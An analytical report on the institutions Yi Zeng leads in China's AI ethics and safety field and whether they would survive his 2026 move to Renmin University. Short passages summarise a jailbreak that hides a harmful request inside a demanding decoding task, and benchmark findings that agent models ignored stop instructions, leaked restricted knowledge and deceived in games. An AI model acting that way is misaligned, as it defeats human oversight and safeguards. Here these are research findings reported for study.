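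Readers of the Global Times article learn nothing about the Center for Long-term AI except that Zeng directs it. Zeng praised the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had put forward a month earlier, and warned about misinformation, unemployment and misuse. He mentioned his seat on a United Nations advisory body but no work by the center. The newspaper also interviewed Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse based part of his argument on his organization's report of more than 150 pages on AI safety in China. The editors may have cut a similar passage about the center's work from Zeng's answer.

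### Who uses the name on papers

Research papers are better evidence because they list their authors' affiliations. The Center for Long-term AI appears as an affiliation on five papers from September 2024 to February 2026.

Two of them, both by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), are about language models already in use. For *StressPrompt*, they wrote 100 prompts describing more and less stressful situations and had 20 people rate them. Models generally did best with moderately stressful prompts. *Jailbreak Antidote* describes a way to make models better at refusing harmful requests by adjusting about 5% of their internal state while they run. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) is about building altruistic AI that can work out what others think and want. The other two are the superalignment essay by Zeng and colleagues and *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues,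 2026), a framework for evaluating the risks of advanced AI.

| Date | Paper | Authors who list the Center for Long-term AI | Of these, on the International Research Center's team page |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Shen and colleagues, on stress | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| October 2024 | Shen and colleagues, on jailbreaks | Several | 2 |
| January 2025 | *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* | 2 | 2 |
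| April 2025 | Zeng and colleagues | 7 of 16 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Tong and colleagues | 7 of 21 | 4 |

Each of the five papers lists Zeng and at least one other person from the International Research Center's team page as authors. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all five papers come from Zeng's own research group. The sample would not include a paper that someone else at the Center for Long-term AI wrote without him.

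Fourteen people list the Center for Long-term AI as an affiliation on these papers. Seven of them, including Zeng, are on the International Research Center's team page, and the other seven all belong to Zeng's BrainCog Lab. All 14 also list at least one other body that Zeng directs, so their salaries probably come from somewhere other than the Center. Any email addresses the papers give are at the Institute or Beijing-AISI.

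Outside partners don't use the Center for Long-term AI's name either. The superalignment essay has five authors from Peking University, Beijing Normal University and the company Wenge. Four of them also list the superalignment laboratory as an affiliation, and two of those four list Beijing-AISI as well, but none lists the center.

Some evidence suggests that the name "Center for Long-term AI" means more than "Zeng's group". In 2024, the authors who listed the center as an affiliation included people from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, where the group's students are enrolled. On the 2025 essay and the 2026 framework, Zeng is the only author from that university who lists it, and most of the others who list it are engineers or other staff. Someone may therefore be deciding who counts as a member. But an informal group could also keep a membership list, so this doesn't establish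 that the center is a legal entity.

Only part of the research is about the long term. The superalignment essay clearly fits the center's name. It argues that people cannot simply impose their values on AI far more capable than they are, and that the two should develop shared values together. The stress experiment fits much less well, since its authors expected it to be useful in customer service, healthcare and emergency response. Its affiliations probably have more to do with who wrote it than with its subject.

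The Center for Long-term AI is most likely a name for some of Zeng's existing staff, with few or no employees of its own. It may also have published reports or statements that a sample of research papers would miss.

### How the title lost its prominence

The latest dated use of the center's name in these records is in the February 2026 framework, where it appears as "Long-term AI, China". The name is missing from the affiliations in the World Internet Conference's reports of November 2025 and November 2026, and from Zeng's author note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a January 2026 paper whose other authors include researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Zeng's colleagues used the name again shortly after the November 2025 and January 2026 omissions, so its absence in November 2026 is poor evidence that the Center for Long-term AI has closed.

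The place of the Center for Long-term AI in Zeng's biographies has changed, however. His title there comes first in his HCSS profile and in *Yi Zeng*, an undated fellow's page from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Both mention the UN advisory body, which dates from October 2023, but not Beijing-AISI, which Zeng's group was listing on papers by September 2024, so they were probably written between those dates. In November 2024 the Paris Peace Forum named both the Center for Long-term AI and Beijing-AISI. By April 2025 the Singapore Conference on AI listed Beijing-AISI and the superalignment laboratory but left out the Center for Long-term AI.

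Zeng seems to use Beijing-AISI as his main title outside the academy. If so, a center can fade without its founder leaving. The older name lost much of its purpose once Zeng had a more useful platform, backed by a city government. Something similar may have happened when the International Research Center replaced BAAI's ethics center in his titles. A center with its own staff would have had people with a reason to keep using its name.

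### The two networks

The AI for Sustainable Development Goals Cooperation Network is named after the goals that UN members set for 2030, such as ending hunger and extreme poverty. Zeng is its founding director and, according to Responsible AI UK, still leads it. The International Research Center describes the network as one of its efforts to build collaborations abroad, so it seems to be more a project of that center than a separate institution.

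The idea may be older than the network. LCFI's biography of Zeng, probably from the early 2020s, lists an "AI for SDGs Think Tank" among the projects he was leading. The similar name suggests that the think tank became part of the network or turned into it, but the biography doesn't describe the think tank's work.

Zeng is also the founding director of the Defense AI and Arms Control Network. The network appears in his biographies from the Paris Peace Forum, HCSS and the UN disarmament institute, where he is a non-resident senior fellow, but not in the International Research Center's description of its collaborations. The center may have left it out to keep military questions separate from its civilian ethics work, or the list may be incomplete.

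These biographies mention no staff, members or second leader for either network, so on this evidence their leadership depends entirely on Zeng. Short biographies normally leave out such details, though, and both networks may have active members and a record of meetings. A network can survive a change of director fairly easily if its members meet and work together without him, but if it is mostly a list of people he knows, a successor would have to rebuild the relationships.

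### The China-UK centre and its second director

The China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, unlike the others, has a leader from outside Zeng's group. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was its co-director in July 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's list of people in its AI safety program. He was also a program director at LCFI and had been the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

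LCFI's biography lists Zeng as co-director of the China-UK centre, while TU Wien's lists him as "Director" and places the centre at the Institute of Automation. TU Wien may have shortened the title, or the arrangement may have changed. Both biographies also list Zeng's post at BAAI, so the centre probably dates from the early 2020s. It would then predate the first clear mention of the International Research Center, which now describes the joint centre as one of its efforts.

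It is hard to tell what the China-UK centre has produced. Its two directors' best-documented joint work is for the World Internet Conference, whose AI safety and governance program they lead together. Its 2025 report proposed a global AI safety system centered on the United Nations. Its 2026 report assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI and found most of them weaker on technical safety and accountability than on setting up institutions. Neither report's list of contributors mentions the China-UK centre.

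Nearly all the writing seems to have been done in China. The 2025 report had 14 writers, including Zeng and six others listed on the International Research Center's team page. The 2026 report had 11, of whom only Zeng and Enmeng Lu are on that page. The rest of the writers came from Zeng's other institutions, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference. None was from Cambridge, although Ó hÉigeartaigh shared the leadership and may have shaped the reports by choosing questions, recruiting foreign experts or commenting on drafts.

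Without Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh could keep the British side of the China-UK centre going and help look for a new Chinese partner. Lu, who helped write both reports, would be an obvious contact but is probably too junior to be a co-director. The Institute of Automation could appoint someone more senior if the centre really belongs to it.

The partnership has continued since Zeng's appointment at Renmin University, and both men were still leading the program in November 2026. They may also be keeping the China-UK centre going, but the documented cooperation has moved with Zeng to his new post, as his ethics projects seem to have done when he left BAAI.

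### Several audiences or several institutions?

Having so many names can help a small group work with different partners without creating a separate organization for each. A disarmament official, a development agency and a British university want different things from a Chinese partner, and each may find it easier to work with a body whose name matches its own field.

Zeng's biographies partly fit this explanation. HCSS wrote its profile for a commission on military AI and included the defense network. Responsible AI UK left that network out and listed the one on sustainable development. But the Paris Peace Forum listed six bodies under Zeng in a single paragraph, including his laboratory, both networks and Beijing-AISI. The forum has broad interests, so a full list is understandable, but it also makes one person's work look like a sizable group of institutions.

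The same thing happens on papers. The stress experiment paper lists BrainCog Lab, Beijing-AISI, the superalignment laboratory and the Center for Long-term AI as affiliations for all six authors. A reader who doesn't know that Zeng directs all four could mistake the work of six people from one laboratory for a collaboration between a national academy, a city institute, a specialized laboratory and an independent center.

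This isn't necessarily deliberate. Researchers often list every organization that supports them, and some funders and hosts require it. Zeng's titles are also public, so anyone who looks him up can see the connection, and nothing here suggests he has tried to hide it.

A more useful test is whether a body brings the group partners it would not otherwise have. The China-UK centre does best because it has a second director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, at Cambridge, although he also works with Zeng through the World Internet Conference and might do so without a joint centre. The two networks could pass if they have active members of their own. The Center for Long-term AI does worst, because everyone who lists it on these papers already works with Zeng under another affiliation. A foreign government that treated agreement between the Center for Long-term AI and the International Research Center as two separate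 Chinese opinions would probably be counting the same people twice.

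## The Beijing safety institute and the superalignment laboratory

Beijing-AISI and the superalignment laboratory look less dependent on Yi Zeng than his other centers do. A city bureau supervises the institute, two universities helped found the laboratory, and both have brought in professors who already had careers of their own. But so far the institute and the laboratory have produced very little visible work led by anyone outside Zeng's group.

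### Beijing-AISI and its supervisor

The institute's Chinese name, 北京前瞻人工智能安全与治理研究院, includes a word for looking ahead (前瞻) that is missing from its usual English name. Some English texts call it the Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which readers could easily mistake for a different organization. Its founding date could not be established, but Zeng's group was using the name on papers by September 2024.

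The fullest description of Beijing-AISI is an undated profile on Liu Chao Lab, the website of a psychology group at Beijing Normal University. According to the profile, the institute studies AI safety and governance, including long-term risks, and tries to connect research with industry self-regulation and government oversight. It has invited "core research forces" from Peking University, Tsinghua University, Beijing Normal University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. A second version of the profile, also from Beijing Normal University, lists six partner companies: Wenge, RealAI, Trusfort, Ascend Innovation, Smartcloud Testing and Jingxi Zhigu. Wenge grew out of the Institute of Automation, so its partnership adds less outside influence than the others might.

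It is hard to tell how much these partners do. An invitation to collaborate could mean a paid post, a joint project or an occasional meeting. Liu Chao, who leads the psychology group, became a research fellow at Beijing-AISI only in 2026, according to a Beijing Normal University curriculum vitae. By then, Liu had already been working with Zeng for at least a year. The institute's budget, board and number of employees could not be established.

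Beijing-AISI's supervisor is the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, which is responsible for the city's industrial policy. If Beijing-AISI is a private non-enterprise unit, like BAAI, it needs the bureau's consent to register, amend its charter and change its legal representative, and the bureau reviews its annual report. The bureau would then have some power over who replaced Zeng, and would be embarrassed if an institute it had approved failed. The Center for Long-term AI has no known supervisor of this kind.

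The bureau's supervision does more for the institute's durability than for its independence. The bureau's job includes promoting the city's AI companies, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) put the core industry's value at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024. Suppose the bureau was presenting a local company's new model to investors when Beijing-AISI found that the model gave useful help with making a pathogen. The institute might still publish the result, but the bureau would have a reason to ask for a delay, and the dean would need the bureau's goodwill on other matters. There is no evidence that this has happened.

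Beijing-AISI is a city institute, but readers may overestimate its status because its English name resembles those of the national AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. It is separate from CnAISDA, the national network. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, names the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao among CnAISDA's prominent figures.

Zeng's group supplied much of the institute's early research. By June 2025, Beijing-AISI listed three papers on its page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Two were Shen and colleagues' papers on stress and jailbreaks. The third described an attack in which the user gives a model a demanding task, such as decoding a message character by character, so that the model is less likely to apply its safety rules to a harmful request within the task. The institute also said it was building evaluation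 systems and safe foundation models with partners.

AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), a statement from a new international research network, lists Zeng's former student Dongcheng Zhao as a senior research fellow of Beijing-AISI. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-chair the network. Zhao is the only expert in its expert group listed under Beijing-AISI. The group also includes Liu Chao and two Peking University scientists who work with Zeng, Yaodong Yang and Yitao Liang, but all three are listed under their universities.

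### The laboratory's partners

The laboratory has a clearer structure. According to Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile*, the Institute of Automation leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as co-founders, and it has more than 50 researchers in fields ranging from AI and brain science to ethics and systems science. The city of Beijing introduced it publicly on 29 March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference there, as one of seven key laboratories that would cooperate on AI safety and governance.

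Beijing normally gives the title of municipal key laboratory to a research team inside a host institution. The superalignment laboratory is therefore probably not a separate legal entity, and the Institute of Automation would control its staff positions and accounts. The title is not especially rare, since the city had 23 municipal key laboratories for AI alone by June 2025. But a formal agreement between three institutions is harder to abandon than a name one research group gave itself.

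Liu Chao is a deputy director of the laboratory. Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* also names three core research fellows from Beijing Normal University: Yin Wang and Qinghua Chen, both professors, and Honghong Tang, an associate professor. It is unclear whether the laboratory has other deputies. Peking University might be expected to have one, and Yang or Liang would be a natural choice, since both list the laboratory as an affiliation on the April 2025 superalignment essay.

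Liu and Yang are the kind of senior colleagues that the International Research Center lacks in Beijing. Liu earned a doctorate in psychology at the University of Michigan in 2010, has been a professor since 2016, and has led several national grants on moral thinking and social emotions. Yang leads a team on the alignment of large language models, according to Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*. Neither depends on Zeng for a job or a degree, so they could disagree with him openly.

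Yang might have disagreed on at least one subject. His team is known for Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In the superalignment essay, Zeng and colleagues call the current use of that method to teach values "very misleading" and argue that it cannot produce truly moral AI. Yang is one of the essay's 16 authors. He may consistently hold that human feedback works for today's models but would fail for much more capable ones, or he may have accepted a sentence he would not have written. Either way, the laboratory includes someone with a different technical approach who could run a different research program.

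The laboratory's current program follows Zeng's approach closely. The essay proposes combining two kinds of alignment. In external oversight, people and automated tests detect and correct bad behavior. In intrinsic alignment, researchers try to give a system a sense of self and something like empathy, so that it avoids harm without being told to. The laboratory's official objectives include the same combination, in nearly the same words.

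The title of a research grant on Liu's curriculum vitae does too. The grant is part of "Superintelligence and Superalignment," a project in the city's science plan. The project runs from 2024 to 2026 with 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Liu leads one task and has 2 million yuan of the money. The project's overall leader could not be established, though Zeng is the obvious guess. The grant began before the laboratory's public launch, which suggests that the city funded this line of research before giving it a laboratory.

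Ten million yuan is a useful sum for a research project but small for an institution. Divided among 50 researchers over three years, it comes to less than 70,000 yuan per person per year, which would not cover a scientist's salary in Beijing. The laboratory may well have other grants, but most of its members are probably employed by the Institute or one of the two universities and would keep their jobs if the laboratory closed.

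The partners are less likely to keep the laboratory going if Zeng leaves than their seniority suggests, because they have other work. Liu has a 4 million yuan share of a separate national project on how emotional and social skills develop in the brain, and Yang has his own team. They could continue the laboratory's work without Zeng, but they could also return to their other projects without losing much. Zeng's junior staff have more reason to keep the laboratory going but less standing to do it.

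### Counting the people

A list of partners gives little idea of who does the work, so it helps to count the writers credited on particular publications. The World Internet Conference's November 2025 report had 12 writers, not counting two of the conference's own staff. It credits five of them jointly to Beijing-AISI, the Institute of Automation and the superalignment laboratory, and seven to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

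Seven of the writers are also on the team page of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Zeng, Enmeng Lu, Jinyu Fan and Cunqing Huangfu are in the joint group, and the doctoral students Zhengqiang Han, Xiaoyang Guo and Aorigele Bao are at the university. Zhengqi Wang is the only person in the joint group who is not on the page.

The same count gives lower figures for three other works. In this table, "partners" means the universities and companies outside the academy that work with Beijing-AISI or the laboratory. The figures for both conference reports exclude the conference's staff.

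| Work | Authors or writers | On the center's team page | From partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment essay, April 2025 | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| World Internet Conference report, November 2025 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| ForesightSafety Bench, February 2026 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| World Internet Conference report, November 2026 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The share of authors from the ethics center appears to have fallen from 58% in November 2025 to 22% a year later. The departure of Fan, Huangfu and the three doctoral students from the group explains most of the fall, more than new recruitment does. Only three of the nine writers in 2026 were new. The other six had also worked on the 2025 report, and four of them were never on the team page, which is partly out of date.

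The low figure for ForesightSafety Bench, a set of safety tests for AI models, is even more misleading. The paper, by Tong and colleagues, has 21 authors, far more people than the ethics center has, and 18 of them list Zeng's BrainCog Lab as an affiliation. Two of the remaining three, Lu and Fan, are on the ethics center's page. The last, Shuai Yang, lists only Beijing-AISI. Twenty of the 21 therefore have another visible connection to a body that Zeng has led.

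Forty-four people contributed to the four works. Ten are on the team page and five come from partners. Of the other 29, 20 list BrainCog Lab as an affiliation. Five more are from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and may be students. The works credit the last four, Shuai Yang, Zhengqi Wang, Kai Li and Peining Wang, to Beijing-AISI. These four are the most likely to be staff the institute hired for itself, although the 2026 report also credits three of them to Renmin University. Only Zeng and Lu contributed to all four works.

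Zeng is an author of every work in this sample, so the counts overrepresent his own staff. Professors at the partner universities may publish research for the laboratory with their own students. Some Beijing-AISI employees may advise city officials or test products for companies, and would rarely appear as authors. The counts are good evidence of who produces the group's best-known publications but poor evidence of the two bodies' other work.

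The World Internet Conference reports also list many outside experts who supplied material or comments. Some of them have ties to Zeng or his centers. The 2025 list includes Vincent Müller, a fellow of the ethics center, under his German university. The 2026 list includes Ammar Younas, Zeng's first foreign doctoral student, under the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators. Yaodong Yang is on both lists under Peking University. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, one of Beijing-AISI's partners, provided several experts for each report but no writers. Most of the other experts have no visible tie to Zeng, so the reports did get input from well outside his group.

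### What ForesightSafety Bench tests

ForesightSafety Bench, a standard set of tests for comparing AI models, is Beijing-AISI's most substantial product so far. It groups 94 risk categories into 20 "pillars". Seven cover basic matters such as privacy, illegal requests and hateful content. Five cover newer risks, including AI in robots, AI in science, manipulation of people, environmental harm and catastrophic loss of control. The last eight cover particular sectors, such as health care, finance and education.

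The researchers tested 22 models from American and Chinese companies. They measured how often each model gave an unsafe response, first to ordinary prompts and then under five kinds of jailbreak. Most models did well on the basic and sector tests but much worse on newer risks. Some models working as agents ignored a person's instruction to stop because they prioritized finishing the task. Others gave out restricted scientific knowledge in response to fairly standard questions, or used deception in games without being asked to.

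Jailbreaks changed the rankings considerably. Meta's Llama models looked safe under direct questioning, but their failure rate rose at least several-fold under attack. Anthropic's Claude models held up best and in a few cases did slightly better. A version of DeepSeek's V3.2 model tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version on several measures. Tong and colleagues take this as support for a general trade-off between reasoning ability and safety, but one pair of models is weak evidence for that.

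The results give some evidence of the institute's independence. Although it sits under a Chinese city bureau, it put an American company's models at the top of its safety ranking and published a weakness in a leading Chinese model. It also tested Doubao, made by the Beijing company ByteDance. An institute that existed only to flatter local industry would have avoided such comparisons. The evidence is limited, however, because DeepSeek's models still ranked close to the top, and showing that Chinese models need better safeguards does not challenge government policy. It would be harder to publish a finding that a national champion had released a dangerous model against official advice, or with official approval.

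The benchmark may also give Beijing-AISI a reputation that depends less on its founders. Its data and website carry the institute's name, and a foreign company can run the tests without knowing who the dean is. Principles and declarations depend much more on the reputation of the people who sign them. But a benchmark needs regular updates, because companies replace their models every few months and new models may have been trained on its questions. If nobody updates it after the current team leaves, it will lose most of its value within a year or two.

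Zeng was the only corresponding author of the 2025 superalignment essay, and he gave an Institute of Automation address. On the benchmark paper he shares that role with Feifei Zhao, who is also joint first author, and both give addresses at Beijing-AISI. Zhao is an associate professor in Zeng's laboratory, so responsibility has moved only within his group. The change is still encouraging, because it is the clearest case in these publications of someone other than Zeng taking the lead on work for the institute.

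### A new head for either body

The institute and the laboratory would face different problems if Zeng left. The bureau that supervises Beijing-AISI has a reason to keep it open, and the institute has a useful name and a public benchmark, but it has few staff who clearly belong to it. The bureau could appoint a dean from one of the partner universities, who would have to persuade Feifei Zhao, Lu and the students to stay, or bring in another team. If most of them followed Zeng, Beijing-AISI could survive as an organization but have to start its research again.

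The researchers are more secure at the laboratory, because the Institute of Automation and the universities employ them, and Liu is already a deputy there. Liu could direct the work on empathy and moral behavior, and Yang the work on large models. But the Institute leads the laboratory and would probably want one of its own scientists as director. Feifei Zhao knows the program best but is junior to both Liu and Yang. A senior scientist from elsewhere in the Institute would have the rank but might not be interested in Zeng's ideas about empathy and living AI.

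*曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a July report on the Chinese news site 观察者网, introduced Zeng as a professor at Renmin University who was still dean of Beijing-AISI. His position at the laboratory is less clear. In an April 2026 copy of his biography, Responsible AI UK listed him as its director, but by November the World Internet Conference was crediting his team to Renmin and Beijing-AISI, without mentioning the laboratory or the Institute of Automation. The city's superalignment project also ends in 2026, and the Institute and its two partner universities will probably have to decide whether to apply for another grant and which scientist should lead it.

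## Yi Zeng's appointment at Renmin University in 2026

On 4 July 2026 the Chinese news site 观察者网 introduced Yi Zeng as Wu Yuzhang Chair Professor at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University of China, a Beijing university best known for economics, law and the social sciences. The article also called him dean of Beijing-AISI but did not mention the Institute of Automation, where he had worked since 2012. Three weeks later, a China News Service report on an AI ethics forum, *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (2026), gave only his Renmin title.

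The Institute hosts the International Research Center and leads the superalignment laboratory. Zeng's appointment is therefore a more direct test of whether the center and laboratory can last without him than the end of his part-time role at BAAI was.

### When the appointment began

Neither article gives a start date, but earlier sources narrow it down. The Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence's English faculty page did not list Zeng in October 2025. On 5 November 2025 he lectured at Peking University's Yenching Academy, which introduced him as a researcher at the Institute and dean of Beijing-AISI. The five affiliations he listed in February 2026 on the safety benchmark by Tong and colleagues did not include Renmin.

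The appointment therefore probably took effect, or at least became public, between February and early July 2026. Zeng could have signed a contract earlier, since researchers usually list the organizations where they did the work, and a paper can take months to write.

An annual report to the school's main donor also suggests that Zeng had not yet started. In *高瓴高礼教育发展基金项目执行报告* (2026), which covers 2025, Renmin University's education foundation highlights recruits from Tsinghua, Peking University, MIT, Cambridge and Microsoft Research. It doesn't mention Zeng, who would have been an obvious name to include.

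### Whether he left the Institute

There is no known statement from Zeng, Renmin or the Institute that he resigned. Chinese universities and academy institutes sometimes share a professor, so he may hold both posts.

There is fairly good evidence that Renmin is now his main employer. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report lists him under Renmin's Gaoling School and Beijing-AISI, whereas its report a year earlier listed him under the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing-AISI. When Zeng had a second job at BAAI, he kept listing the Institute and using his Institute email address. He would probably have done the same if he had only added a part-time post at Renmin.

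His title is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Chinese universities often use *jiangxi* for full-time chair professors and *jiangzuo* for visiting ones. Zeng's title uses *jiangxi*, but universities don't apply the distinction consistently. His salary, the length of his contract and any limits on outside work are unclear.

The main contrary evidence is the team page of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which in August 2026 still listed Zeng as director and the Institute as his employer. That page has several outdated entries, so it is weak evidence of his job that month. Responsible AI UK's biography had the same information in April 2026, but it is undated and could have been written long before.

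In July 2025 BrainCog Lab listed Zeng as a principal investigator at the academy's Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology and as a professor in two schools of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, one for future technology and one for the humanities. He could have left the Institute and kept any of these posts, which would let him keep supervising the academy's students.

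### What Renmin offers

The Gaoling School opened in April 2019 and is fairly small. According to the education foundation, it has 25 full-time teachers, five of them full professors, and 623 students, including 255 doctoral students. A new chair professor would be a significant addition.

Zeng's subject would also be new to the school. Its October 2025 faculty page lists mainly specialists in search, recommendation systems, language models and machine learning theory. One of them, Xiting Wang, works on explainable and trustworthy AI, but none of the biographies mentions AI ethics or brain-inspired AI. The school has a municipal key laboratory for "large models and smart governance", but the foundation describes this kind of governance as using AI to run cities, for example by allocating public housing.

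The faculty page describes the school's executive dean, Ji-Rong Wen, as BAAI's chief scientist, and two of Wen's colleagues have also held BAAI posts. Wen and Zeng may well have known each other through BAAI before the appointment, but it is unclear whether that played any part in it.

The school's funding comes from different sources than an academy institute's. Zhang Lei, a Renmin graduate who founded the investment firm Hillhouse (Gaoling in Chinese), pledged 300 million yuan (about $42 million) in 2018. The school had received 160 million yuan of this by the end of 2025 and spent 15 million of it that year. Since its founding, it has also signed more than 250 contracts with companies and other organizations. These are worth about 125 million yuan, compared with just over 70 million yuan in national and provincial research grants.

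These sources could give Zeng more freedom from the state, but they bring other pressures. The school's partners include Kuaishou and Baichuan, which both develop AI models, and the school builds its own family of language models, YuLan. If Zeng's group tested YuLan and found that it readily helped users plan a cyberattack, he would be criticizing colleagues at his own school. He could face the same problem at the Institute, which has also built large models.

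The school would find it hard to take in the whole ethics center, whose ten people at the Institute would equal 40% of the school's teaching staff. Most would need non-teaching posts, perhaps on short contracts paid from research grants. A few could move quickly, but moving all of them would take money and the university's approval.

### Who changed affiliation

Zeng led both of the World Internet Conference's reports, which came out a year apart, so they allow the closest comparison of people before and after the appointment. This table shows the writers' affiliations as listed in each report, excluding the conference's own staff.

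| Writers | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu, Zhengqi Wang | Beijing-AISI, Institute of Automation, superalignment laboratory | Renmin University, Beijing-AISI |
| Kai Li, Peining Wang | Not credited | Renmin University, Beijing-AISI |
| Jinyu Fan, Cunqing Huangfu | Beijing-AISI, Institute of Automation, superalignment laboratory | Not credited |
| Gongce Cao, Yu Chen, Jiawei Xie | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences |
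| Zhengqiang Han, Xiaoyang Guo, Aorigele Bao, Jin Wang | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | Not credited |
| Yuxuan Peng | Not credited | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences |

The 2026 report lists Zeng, Lu, Zhengqi Wang and two others under a joint heading for Renmin and Beijing-AISI, without showing who belongs to which. Lu and Zhengqi Wang may have followed Zeng to Renmin, or perhaps only Zeng is at Renmin and the other four work at Beijing-AISI.

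Lu's earlier affiliations make this more likely. On the February 2026 benchmark, Lu and Fan both listed Beijing-AISI, the superalignment laboratory and the Center for Long-term AI, but did not name the Institute. Both may already have been working mainly for Beijing-AISI before anyone reported Zeng's new post, so there is no firm evidence that any staff member moved to Renmin.

It is also hard to tell where the people missing from the 2026 report were working. Fan and Huangfu may have stayed at the Institute, found other jobs or worked on something else that year. Han, Guo and Bao were doctoral students and may have been finishing their theses.

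One staff member, Dongcheng Zhao, certainly changed jobs but stayed within the academy, moving to its brain science center at roughly the same time as Zeng's appointment. The move may have been an ordinary promotion.

Four of the nine writers in 2026 were still from the academy's university, including one newcomer, Peng. At least some of them are probably Zeng's students, which would mean he was still working with the academy's students that autumn. But Chinese doctoral students normally stay enrolled where they were admitted even if their supervisor takes a job elsewhere, so this doesn't show whether he had left the Institute. New students would be better evidence, because any he recruits through Renmin will list it as their affiliation on their first papers.

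Twenty of the benchmark's 21 authors listed Beijing-AISI as an affiliation, including almost everyone from Zeng's BrainCog Lab. Zeng is still dean of Beijing-AISI, so he could keep directing most of the same people there without moving any of them to Renmin. It is unclear whether Feifei Zhao and the rest of the lab have changed employers since February. The affiliations on their next technical papers should help settle this, particularly if they no longer include Beijing-AISI.

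### Who runs the two bodies now

It is unclear who directs the International Research Center. Zeng is the only director listed on the August 2026 team page, which is the latest evidence. There is no sign of an acting director or a search for a successor. If Zeng has left the Institute, its leaders may have let him keep the title while they decided what to do.

It is also unclear whether Zeng still directs the superalignment laboratory. The director of a Chinese key laboratory usually comes from the host institution's staff, so if Zeng has given up his Institute post, he has probably given up the laboratory too. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report mentions neither the Institute nor the laboratory, which may be because he has left both or because the report lists only two affiliations for each person.

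The work seems to have continued under new names. At the July ethics forum, Zeng argued that safe AI needs built-in self-awareness, perspective-taking and empathy, as well as outside oversight. This is almost identical to the superalignment laboratory's program. China News Service also reported that his team had cataloged 176 kinds of bad human behavior and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models. The team probably did much of that work before Zeng joined Renmin, but the article connects him only with Renmin.

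The conference's 2026 report is a similar case. It compares 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The comparison resembles the ethics center's AGILE Index, and Zeng and Lu worked on both, but the new one comes from Renmin and Beijing-AISI and does not mention the Institute. Neither this report nor the 2025 one names the ethics center, so only the Institute's absence is new.

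### Research on losing a leading scientist

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) is the best-known economic study of how losing an eminent colleague affects scientists. It covers 112 leading American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Unexpected deaths are better evidence than departures because they have little to do with how well the collaborators were doing, whereas stars may leave when a group is already in trouble.

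Azoulay and colleagues compared the dead scientists' co-authors at medical schools with similar co-authors of living stars. After a star's death, the co-authors' publication output, weighted by journal influence, fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover. The losses depended more on how close a co-author's research topics were to the star's than on whether the two worked in the same place. This suggests that the co-authors' output fell mainly because of losing the star's ideas.

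Those figures probably understate how much Zeng's staff would lose if he stopped working altogether. The co-authors in the study held faculty posts and mostly had other collaborators, whereas Lu and Dongcheng Zhao have no listed publications without Zeng. Lu also works on the same governance topics as Zeng, and the study's results suggest that losses are larger for co-authors who share topics.

But Zeng is still working, and a move has nearly the opposite effects from a death. When a star scientist dies, collaborators lose the scientist's ideas and advice, while the host institution keeps the laboratory, the posts and usually the people. A scientist who moves can go on advising everyone, especially when the new office is a few kilometers away, as Renmin is from the Institute. The collaborators may lose nothing, but the old host may lose more than it would after a death, because staff, students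 and projects can follow the scientist.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat later studied moves directly in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space* (2012). They looked at how often other scientists cited papers that leading life scientists had written before changing institutions. Citations from the old location barely fell, while citations from the new one rose markedly. By analogy, researchers at the Institute would keep using Zeng's earlier work and those at Renmin would use it more. But neither study measured whether a center closely identified with a star scientist stayed open.

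Zeng's appointment may harm his students more than his colleagues. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Fabian Waldinger studied German mathematics departments after the Nazi government expelled many of their professors. Doctoral students in departments that lost their best professors were less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal or to become full professors. Those students lost their teachers abruptly and often completely, whereas Zeng's students can still reach him, so the harm should be much smaller if he keeps supervising them.

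Losing a leading researcher can also help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after eminent life scientists died, their collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader who was still alive. Zeng is still a leading figure in Chinese AI ethics, so his move doesn't make the field as a whole easier for outsiders to enter. But it could make room for new work at the Institute, where a new director might drop the research on empathetic machines and take up questions that Zeng's group has neglected.

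### Possible outcomes

The ethics center could continue under a successor, move with Zeng or survive in name only. It could also carry on much as before if Zeng has kept his Institute post.

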